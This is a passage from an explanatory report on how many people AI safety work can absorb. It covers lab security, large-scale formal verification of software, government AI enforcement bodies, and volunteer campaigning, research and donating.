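Expert staff are also expensive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that designs standards for audits, wanted to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year, including the institute's other spending, and nearly as much as the total prize money for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

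### Security staff

A lab's security staff decide who can open which files, watch for unusual copying, look for weaknesses in the company's defences and respond to break-ins. The blog Secret Third Thing, by a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, lists the problems that matter most for very powerful AI, including protecting model weights and research ideas from well-funded attackers and preventing tampering with training data.

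AI labs want many people with information security skills. In an analysis from April 2026 or earlier, nearly half of the AI lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for these skills. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers important, so the share among all lab vacancies is probably lower. *Secret Third Thing* reports that security jobs outside the labs are especially hard to fill because they pay much less.

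Security is weakest-link work because a thief needs only one way in. Suppose there are twenty ways to steal a model's weights. Nineteen each have a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, and one, perhaps a forgotten old server, has a 30% chance. The yearly risk of theft is about 42%. Closing ten of the nineteen would reduce it only to 36%, while making the old server as safe as the others would reduce it to 18%.

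A lab can benefit from many security staff even though it should let very few people near the weights, since each additional person with access gives attackers another way in. A specialist who finds the weakest point, such as a forgotten server, can remove most of the danger, and several specialists can search different parts of the company at once. They are useful only if they have the authority to fix what they find and if they look for the weakest point, since improving defences that already work achieves little, however many people do it.

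Security work does less well on the other tests. Its success is hard to check, because a year without a known theft may mean that the defences are good, that nobody tried or that nobody noticed. Security specialists often have wide access, so a careless one can do more damage than most employees. That makes the work a poor choice for volunteers and beginners.

But unlike alignment research, security needs people whom other industries already train. *Secret Third Thing* proposes a programme for engineers with at least a few years of experience, which could be as short as a six-week, part-time discussion group. An engineer who has protected a bank's systems would already know how to do security, and would only have to learn what is special about AI models. McAleese found only 21 FTEs at independent AI security organisations in 2025, so even a few dozen such engineers would make a noticeable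 difference outside the labs.

The same blog suggests building AI systems that audit whether labs follow their own safety procedures. These could read far more documents and logs than people can, and a lab could wipe their memory afterwards to protect its secrets. But they would need deep access to the lab's systems, so even very cheap auditors could weaken its security. An attacker who took control of one could make it approve unsafe practices or use it as a new way into those systems.

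### Proving that software is safe

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program has no security holes of a certain kind, instead of searching for them one by one. This is called formal verification, and it means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. A separate program checks the proof, so strangers can contribute proofs without anyone having to trust them.

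That should make it ideal work for a large group, and a contest has tested the idea. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offered rewards for verifying the standard library of the programming language Rust, which is code that nearly all Rust programs depend on. The library has about 34,000 functions, or small units of code. The organisers split the work into separate challenges with clear rules for success, and anyone could enter.

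The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports that at least 21 outside contributors, from only four institutions, submitted more than 450 sets of changes. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 harnesses by hand. These are short pieces of code that set up a function so that a verification tool can examine it. Progress then levelled off around October 2025, with most of the library still untouched. The work could easily be divided and checked by machine, but few programmers had the skill it required, and the rewards did not increase their number.

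AWS engineers then built Autoharness, a tool that writes harnesses. It applies the same method to every function in the library that it can handle, without using an AI model. It produced 16,748 harnesses, 23 times as many as people had written, and 11,970 of them passed. Many of these passes are weak evidence. Only 989 functions, including those that people verified by hand, met the strictest standard, which checks a function against a full statement of what it requires and guarantees. Autoharness also had to skip more than 9,600 functions. Specialists are still needed for the hardest cases. Researchers working by hand verified one especially intricate module for every way another program could use it, which Autoharness's method cannot do.

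In October 2026, Anthropic reported that, with its partner Theorem, it had used Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to repair the code before the proof would work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) lists 15 authors, about one for every eight libraries. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, although they proved much more than that it wouldn't crash.

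The four tests explain why AI systems could do this so well. Each library is a separate job, so many copies of Claude can work at once. The proof checker rejects a bad proof immediately, so nobody has to supervise the reasoning, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. In most other work, an employer who replaces people with AI systems has to worry about subtle mistakes, but here the checker catches them whether a person or an AI system made them.

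People still have to decide what to prove, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is worth little. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where existing tests feed data into the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of computer. They show that the program would finish without crashing or misusing memory, but not that it gives the right answer or is safe when used in another way. Choosing which guarantees matter for a lab's servers is like choosing the threat in an evaluation, and just as hard to divide among many people.

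When bugs are found without proofs, people have to check the results. Anthropic also uses Claude to look for security flaws in widely used open-source software. Outside security firms review what Claude finds and notify the software's maintainers, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers now receive so many reports that Anthropic considers their workload, as well as the severity of a flaw, before contacting them. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered some of its published totals, partly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated others it had found. People who want to help secure this software may now do more good by reviewing and fixing bugs than by finding more.

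## What does policy and government work require, and how many people can it use?

METR's employees could work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited them. To make that kind of access compulsory, somebody has to turn a research finding into a law, and somebody else has to enforce it.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose researchers discover that AI companies' own tests keep missing dangerous behaviour that outside testers find. They conclude that the companies making the most capable models should have to let outsiders examine those models.

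A policy researcher works out which companies and tests the rule should cover, and how to protect trade secrets. A drafter turns these decisions into legal text that fits existing law. An adviser to a legislator judges whether the idea deserves the legislator's time and which bill could include it, while an advocate looks for supporters and finds out what opponents would accept. If the proposal becomes law, a regulator tells companies what they must do, asks for evidence and punishes those that break the rules. An auditor examines the models and the companies' records.

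In the US, a proposal like this stalled. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require frontier labs to have a licensed auditor. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, this all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress. Lawmakers then tried to give the government's AI testing centre more money through a second bill, but a House rule capped the centre's funding at $20 million, a fifth of what the first bill would have authorised.

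Avoiding these two obstacles takes someone who knows the rules of the House and can predict which clause will lose votes. Neither obstacle had anything to do with how to audit a model.

The European Union got further. It set up an AI Office in January 2024, and its AI Act came into force that August, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Since August 2025, the makers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce the risk that their models will cause large-scale harm. The European Commission could not enforce this duty for the first year, so the AI Office held technical talks with the companies about how to improve. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

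Three weeks later, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of the most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies, so it has seen these dealings from their side.

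### Why the early steps use few people

A second lawyer may catch mistakes in a draft, but twenty would mostly argue about the wording. A legislator's adviser has limited time for meetings, so a fiftieth advocate making the same request mostly takes time from the other 49.

The few people who do this work need to know which committee matters, who trusts whom and when a bill is about to move. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that lawmaking tends to alternate between long quiet periods and short bursts of activity. He thought a frightening incident might suddenly create a lot of interest in strengthening the US testing centre. Anyone who only then starts to learn how Congress works will probably be too late. This is a reason to train more advisers and drafters than are needed in a quiet year, although some of them will achieve little until the next burst.

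MATS's interviewees said people learn much of this by practising under somebody experienced, so the supply of supervisors limits how many people can do this work too. Location and nationality limit the number further. People who work on US policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and most EU work is in Brussels. Some government jobs also require a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

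The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires every applicant to be an EU citizen with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. A legal officer also needs a law degree, two or three years of relevant experience that includes compliance checks or investigations, and some knowledge of the legal problems of AI. The US testing centre employs only US citizens, who must work in person, so a lawyer with only Indian citizenship could work for neither office.

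These limits apply separately to each capital, so the first adviser in Seoul adds a lot even though an extra one in Washington may add little. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does research and trains people for AI policy, wants someone to found an organisation that places AI experts in governments outside the US. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) names the UK, the EU institutions, Taiwan and South Korea as places with few comparable programmes.

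### What is known about demand

The most detailed public evidence on what governance employers want is still a survey Sam Clarke published in 2023. It suggested that charities, think tanks and AI companies all needed researchers who could develop their own valuable research agendas. Some teams at the companies also wanted people to help implement policies. The survey is now more than three years old, and the AI Office did not exist when Clarke did it.

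Almost nobody has published comparable data since. Some unpublished data reportedly show a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who understand both the technology and policy. MATS's interviews also pointed to the second shortage. Outsiders can't check how the unpublished data were collected.

A spring 2026 count found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for governance work. The person who made the count guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. If the guess is about right, one year's graduates could outnumber the roughly 300 people at the governance and advocacy organisations on McAleese's list, so many graduates must find work in governments or companies, or leave the field. According to GovAI, former participants in its programmes went to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, among other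 places, in 2025.

GovAI's fellowship receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places. Yet at least a few governance fellowships did not fill all their places, possibly because too few applicants met their requirements.

### Does putting policy into practice get under 10% of research funding?

People who want more advocates and drafters sometimes cite a figure that work on putting safety policies into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research. The figure comes from a report that the think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned from Michael Dickens. Rethink Priorities' summary of the report attributes the figure to "quick estimates". In the main text, Dickens writes that he has not seriously tried to measure how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, though his sense is that research gets much more money. He also says that he has no background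 in policy.

Governance has roughly three researchers for every advocate, according to Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn data, cited by Dickens. McAleese's list gives almost the same ratio, with 2.8 full-time equivalents in governance for each one in advocacy. If all of McAleese's technical and governance staff count as researchers, there are about 830 researchers and 79 advocates, or just under one advocate for every ten researchers. Technical research also needs computing power and pays high salaries, so advocacy's share of the money is probably smaller than its share of the people.

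The figure is therefore plausible for advocacy groups, but it is misleading for the whole process of turning research into rules that companies obey, because regulators do much of that work. Adding only the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit would raise the share from just under 10% to about 14%.

A small share also doesn't prove that the next person should become an advocate. Dickens argues that advocacy is more urgent because research takes a long time to have an effect and powerful AI may arrive soon. That is a good argument if there are bills to influence and people who know how to influence them. Otherwise, extra advocates will compete for the same meetings.

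### Who enforces the rules now

The European Union and the United States have taken very different approaches.

| | EU AI Office | US testing centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Probably about 30 |
| Vacancies | About 40 contract jobs expected in 2027, if the budget allows | None at the end of September 2026 |
| Power over AI companies | Can demand information and access to models, and can fine companies | None, because companies take part voluntarily |

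Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, attributes the EU staff figures to a European commissioner's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower number for the unit that uses the new powers. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. These may be the same jobs as the 40 or so that the Commission has advertised, so adding the two numbers could count the same jobs twice.

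The AI Office has grown slowly. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had just over 140 in 2026, which suggests that it missed this target or lost people. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until July 2026.

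The office already has many rules to enforce. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists duties for everyone who provides a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The makers of the most advanced models must also deal with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and the law bans some uses of AI, including systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. But the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

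The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently. It tests AI models, including some unreleased ones, but no law requires companies to cooperate or act on its findings. The UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISSI's staff, which suggests that CAISSI has about 30 people.

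In December 2025 the centre, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, was inviting AI experts to get in touch (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). By the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. Few people doubt that the centre has work for more staff, but its budget is $10 million to $15 million a year, depending on whether a temporary loan is counted.

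### Could enforcement employ many more people?

Some enforcement work is easy to split among people. The AI Office wants operations specialists to sort incoming messages and chase missed deadlines, and paralegals to organise case files and do a first review of evidence. Paralegals need a relevant diploma and two years' experience, while knowledge of AI is helpful but not required. Two paralegals can work on different companies' files without talking to each other, and a lawyer can quickly check a summary against the original document.

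Incident reporting could use people in a similar way. The AI Office now has one online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. If it received 1,000 reports a year and each took a day to assess, it would need about five people. With 20,000 reports, it would need nearly a hundred. It would still need specialists for the few reports that reveal something new.

Only a small number of companies make the most dangerous models, which limits the number of inspectors. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit.

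An American estimate comes out at a similar size. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give the testing centre more money, calculated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. About $52 million of this would go on its four main kinds of work. At the institute's figure of $350,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for about 150 people, before managers and support staff:

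- 70 to develop tests and standards
- 39 to run tests and follow developments in AI
- 29 to share findings and work with industry and other countries
- 10 to bring in outside expertise

The institute thinks that some of this work could use many more people. Nobody yet knows how to test reliably for a backdoor, a hidden weakness planted in a model, so more researchers could try different approaches. The institute kept its estimate low because people outside government can do much of this research. It also assumes that most tests will last for years once built. METR's experience suggests they won't, since METR has needed longer and longer tasks to keep up with better models.

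Together, the two proposals would create a few hundred jobs. Even if several other governments built similar bodies, the total would probably stay in the hundreds or low thousands.

Compliance with the wider AI Act could employ far more people. National authorities in 27 countries share enforcement, and more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. When the high-risk rules take effect, many ordinary businesses will need somebody who understands them. But most of these jobs will have little to do with catastrophic risk. Checking the labels on AI-generated videos, for example, is useful but does not make humans less likely to lose control of AI.

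Writing standards falls between the work that can use many people and the work that needs a few specialists. GovAI would like a new organisation to write "proto-standards", short documents that set out, for example, how hard it should be to get around a model's safeguards. GovAI considers the lack of these documents a serious obstacle to progress. A small staff could coordinate dozens of part-time experts from companies, universities and governments, who could keep their jobs.

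Difficulty recruiting also limits how many people governments can use, even where there is money. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top US federal salary at around $250,000, which is about half of METR's highest advertised salary. The AI Office offers one-year contracts that can be extended to six years at most, which may put off people with secure jobs.

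### How this work can go wrong

A badly written rule can add paperwork without making models safer, or slow down careful developers while reckless ones carry on elsewhere. Dickens is not very worried about poor drafting, because legislatures can change a law that doesn't work. The first environmental laws, for example, were weak, and later ones strengthened them. His brief review of historical cases suggested that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not, though he also found counterexamples.

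This is some comfort if a rule merely does too little, but less if a law prevents other laws, such as a weak federal act that overrides stricter state rules. AI may also change faster than a legislature can correct its own mistakes.

Advocates can do harm before any law exists. Dickens believes much past advocacy backfired because it told people how important AI would be, which encouraged them to build it. He advises advocates to talk about the danger instead. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he says he doesn't understand why and may be missing something.

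It is harder to restore a government testing centre's credibility than to fix a bad clause. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the American testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says critics fear that the government could now alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Hiring more testers would not resolve the doubts about credibility, because a test result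 is of little use if people suspect that politicians have edited it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the second of the American bills, would give the centre some protection by writing its role into statute, making it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of it. The EU makes its recruits follow rules on conflicts of interest, and has set up a panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement. It also puts lawyers and technical staff on the same investigations, so that engineers can point out demands that make no technical sense and lawyers can catch procedural mistakes before a company uses them to challenge a fine.

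Outside government, organisations rely more on advice. GovAI gives people who want to found new projects a year's salary and regular meetings with its senior staff. It considers a deliberate decision not to launch an acceptable result.

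## How can people help without a full-time job in the field?

Few people can spend a year founding an organisation, and most applicants for AI safety jobs don't get one. Wiblin thinks millions of people could help with AI safety in their spare time, and suggests in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that they begin by telling friends and colleagues about their worries, posting about them online and contacting their elected representatives.

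People can also volunteer their professional skills, do research part-time or give money. The table rates these options by the three properties Lawsen wanted Task Y to have.

| Option | Can people with other careers do it? | Does it stay effective as more people join? | Can they see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | Yes | Probably, if they are spread across many constituencies | Sometimes |
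| Skilled volunteering | Yes, if they have a skill someone needs | Only with enough coordinators | Usually |
| Part-time research | Some can | Only with enough mentors | Often |
| Donating | Yes, if they have money to spare | Only if there are good projects to fund | Rarely |

### What campaigners do

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. In a typical month, a volunteer might go to a local meeting, hand out leaflets and write to a politician. PauseAI UK mainly asks its local groups to deliver a standard talk to different audiences, meet their MPs and get people to protests.

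In April 2026 PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, ran *PauseCon US*, a four-day event in Washington where volunteers learned how to lobby and then visited the offices of their own members of Congress. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's favourable account, describes organisers who talked to people at festivals and followed up repeatedly with their representatives. Supporters with less time can use PauseAI's online tool to send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute.

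Beginners need some help. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then had a discouraging meeting with a staff member who said no constituent had ever raised AI. The Australian group now shares sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting. This help takes a few hours of somebody's time, while a junior researcher may need years of supervision.

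### How many people take part

Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI has more than 15 national groups and that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month. Its French group has over a hundred paying members. Fournes runs PauseAI, and the piece is a fundraising appeal. ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. One person can send several messages, so fewer people probably took part.

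Turnout at the protests has varied, according to news reports. In October 2026 the campaign group Irreplaceable organised rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November, and that two weeks later hundreds joined a march in London led by other groups.

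PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, but a commenter disputed this. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, but half of them came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. The commenter put the earlier protests at 20, 20 and 40 people, and thought these four numbers did not show exponential growth. If the February and November crowds are comparable, attendance has since grown faster than PauseAI UK claimed, because doubling every seven months would have turned 300 people into about 700 by November. But the November rally followed a surge of public attention to AI risk, so it may not show a lasting trend.

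PauseAI UK hopes that a serious AI accident could one day bring a million people to a march in Westminster and push the prime minister to negotiate a pause. One commenter guessed that there is a 50% chance that its growth continues, a 10% chance of a big enough accident and a 10% chance that the government responds, or 0.5% for all three. A 0.5% chance of a treaty might still be worth paying for, since PauseAI UK costs only about £100,000 a year.

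### Does contacting politicians work?

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the most detailed figures and compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its two writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. From December 2024 to May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three staff did most of the outreach, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Roughly half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign later signed.

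Ordinary supporters contributed much less. They sent more than 10,000 emails, which by lgonza's estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took five minutes, supporters spent 80 to 170 hours per signature. Three people working full-time for 16 months put in about 7,000 hours, so if they won all the other signatures, each one took them about 60 hours. If each email took only one minute, supporters spent less than 35 hours per signature, which is less than the full-time workers did. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet ControlAI's staff, an effect the estimate leaves out.

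Mass letter-writing has achieved more in other campaigns. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began asking people to write to their MPs in favour of a climate law, and around 200,000 did. 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign started. But Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and most people had already heard of climate change. In a 2023 Greenpeace campaign, 2,500 trained volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors. The campaign produced 223,737 pledges from voters but only about 10,000 emails to election candidates. lgonza chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful, so the comparison can't show how often mass campaigns fail.

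An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators would hear from constituents about a bill. The legislators who were contacted were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. This is a large effect for a few phone calls, but the experiment covered one bill in one state, and a national politician deciding whether to restrict AI companies will also hear from those companies.

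The effect of each message to a politician probably depends on how many others they have received, so a volunteer in a constituency where nobody has raised AI probably adds more than another one in central London. PauseAI UK would like 20 volunteers in each of the UK's 650 constituencies, or 13,000 people in total. Campaigning could therefore use thousands of people in the UK alone, provided they don't all live in the same few cities.

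By September 2026, bills in both the US and the UK sought to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Campaigners had lobbied for such bans, but politicians had also seen AI improve quickly, so nobody can say how much volunteers contributed. ControlAI had a clearer influence on an amendment that British MPs proposed in March 2026, because it helped draft the text. The amendment would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency. Parliament had not considered it by May.

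### Do protests work?

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where they already have support. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to get around this. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and fewer people came where it rained. The dry places later gave Republicans more votes, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional protester added between 7 and 14 Republican votes at the next election.

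Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests had the opposite effect, and in 1968 they probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

Both studies suggest that protests can change elections, and Wasow's also shows that they can backfire badly. But the movements in these studies were far larger than the one against advanced AI. A few hundred people marching past an office may get into the newspapers but have little chance of deciding an election.

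### Could campaigning backfire?

Supporters of mass campaigning argue that good briefings aren't enough, because politicians who agree with an expert in private have no reason to act until voters care. Da Rui and Fournes cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. AI companies also have much better access to governments. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters during roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign, and about one with ControlAI.

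ControlAI's own results are some evidence against this argument, since about half of the uncommitted politicians it met signed its statement when there was little public pressure to do so. But signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting against their party. Briefings seem to be enough to win sympathy, and public pressure may matter more when politicians vote.

Some critics fear that a mass movement would turn AI safety into a left-right fight. There is little sign of this in Britain, where Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs all signed the shutdown amendment. In the US, the super PAC Leading the Future, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it received no new donations in the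 third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety became major funders, so supporting regulation was not obviously a liability in that election. The Tea Party study is less reassuring, because those rallies worked by strengthening one party, which PauseAI is trying to avoid.

Another fear is that aggressive campaigners will make politicians and companies less willing to talk to everyone else. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, one person complained that the head of PauseAI US had repeatedly made personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and that this made the group hard to work with. A PauseAI US employee replied that it is right to confront people who join AI companies, and that the group's main priority is getting volunteers to meet Congress. PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leaders, but another commenter thought the public would judge each by what the other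 did. The dispute shows that campaigners can damage relations within the field, but it isn't evidence that any politician has stopped listening.

A campaign that grows by welcoming people with any complaint about AI could also end up with a law that addresses the most popular complaint rather than the risk of extinction. A director of PauseAI's Australian group estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. At a protest outside OpenAI's office in October, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". ControlAI refuses to support bans on new data centres because such bans do not address the risk from superintelligence.

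Companies might also use the movement's demands to get rules that protect their own position. Critics of PauseAI pointed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that they say fell under the control of the industry it regulated. Another commenter replied that this can happen to any regulator, whether or not a popular movement asked for it. The example is therefore a better reason to write laws carefully than to avoid campaigning for them.

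PauseAI tries to limit these risks by committing to nonviolence, staying out of party politics and making its national groups sign a licence it can withdraw. These rules have not been seriously tested, because the movement is still small. They would be hardest to enforce after a disaster, when thousands of people who had never read them might join in a week.

### Skilled volunteering

Someone who would rather not lobby can offer a professional skill. AISafety.com, a website that lists courses, jobs and other resources, has the equivalent of 1.25 paid employees and "lots of volunteers", according to its *About us* page. It runs on about $100,000 a year. Its *Volunteer projects* page lists work such as testing the website with users, promoting it and writing code. Another project takes readers' suggested corrections to its articles about AI safety. A volunteer might spend two evenings in a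 typical month fixing a web page or improving an article.

Readers of Lawsen's piece had similar ideas in 2019, including translating important texts, editing unpolished papers and improving Wikipedia articles. Specialists can now do more unusual work, such as settling the disputed questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* or reviewing security flaws that AI systems have found. After a PauseAI conference in Brussels, a group of lawyers began looking into whether they could sue governments for neglecting AI risk.

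Much of this work divides easily, and volunteers can see the results, such as a corrected article or a working page. But somebody has to choose the tasks, explain them and check the results. Forty volunteers who each give four hours a month provide about as much time as one full-time employee. If a coordinator spends an hour a month on each volunteer, that offsets a quarter of the time they give. The gain disappears if many of them leave after the first month.

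One of the projects on AISafety.com's list was looking for an owner, which fits Kulveit's view that a coordinator with enough time is worth more than several extra helpers. PauseAI UK has tried to reduce the coordinator's work with a website where volunteers can claim clearly defined tasks and log their progress. There is little evidence that any of this makes AI safer. A well-kept list of jobs probably saves applicants time, but it doesn't create more jobs.

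### Part-time research

SPAR and AI Safety Camp let people try research without leaving their jobs or degrees. A participant might spend a typical month reading papers, running a few experiments and discussing the results with a mentor. Most people with a demanding job and no technical or policy background would struggle to do this, so part-time research meets Lawsen's first condition for only some people.

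The best-known evidence on whether such programmes work is *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which the camp's organisers commissioned. Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants, looked up what they had done since, and estimated that 5 to 10% had plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. That is $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which is cheap if the estimate is right. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on what participants would have done without the camp, which they may not know themselves.

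This measure is more useful than the share of participants who finish a project, publish a paper or later get a job. A programme that accepts only the strongest applicants could do well on all three even if it taught them nothing. But the estimate means that at least 90% of participants did not become researchers because of the camp. Some would have become researchers anyway, some learned that research didn't suit them, and some may have produced a useful result before going back to their old work.

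Established researchers supply much of the supervision, so part-time programmes compete with fellowships and employers for the same people. If each of SPAR's 130 projects takes two hours of a mentor's time a week, together they need 260 hours a week, or six or seven full-time jobs. This is a modest amount for a field of a thousand people, and the good mentors whom MATS turns away could provide some of it. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on whether participants find jobs afterwards, since someone who finishes a good project and can't find one may leave the field.

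Paid programmes for outsiders also exist, but they are harder to fit around a job. In November 2026 cleverhack noted that most recruit only once or twice a year and that many winter places were already taken. Somebody who misses a deadline could wait six months for another chance.

### Donating

Donors need no training or supervision and can live anywhere. A dentist who can't do alignment research can help pay someone who can. One reader told Kulveit that earning to give seemed "a pretty endlessly scalable use of people".

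Kulveit disagreed, arguing in *What to do with people?* and the discussion below it that the movement was shorter of structures and networks than of money. He asked readers to imagine that Open Philanthropy had another billion dollars, and to consider how much more good work would get done. He still thought donations could do a lot of good if they paid for what was missing. He pointed out that a philosophy researcher in Prague might earn only £1,100 a month, and would almost certainly do better to stay in research than leave to earn money for charity.

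The shortage of supervisors in technical research supports Kulveit's argument, because more money can't produce experienced people quickly. But Da Rui and Fournes say that the campaign group PauseAI lacks money more than willing people, and had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety. All three have worked in this kind of campaigning and may favor it, but their claim is plausible, since PauseAI's whole budget for three years would pay one of METR's highest advertised salaries for little more than a year.

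Small donors can matter a lot to a group of that size. PauseAI says it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. If 500 people each gave $50 a month, they would cover the $300,000, and about 1,700 people would cover the $1 million. The same 500 people would cover less than 5% of the annual budget of the audit institute that wanted $13 million for two years.

New fortunes from AI are making small donations less important to organisations that wealthy donors already like. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and many people in the field expect its employees to give generously. If a wealthy donor will fill any gap left in an organisation's budget, another $600 from a teacher changes very little.

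Small donations are worth more to groups that can't or won't take Anthropic money, such as METR. A group that wants to stop Anthropic may not get much from people who own its shares. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money" and thought PauseAI US might be one.

Small donors whose incomes don't depend on AI also offer some protection against a crash in the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the field's largest funders would lose a lot of money too. One person Chen consulted said that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. A thousand people giving $50 a month would provide $600,000 a year,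 which could not replace those funders but could keep two groups the size of PauseAI open. Another commenter thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because AI safety would need money less urgently if AI development had slowed down.

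## Why do posts stay empty when thousands apply?

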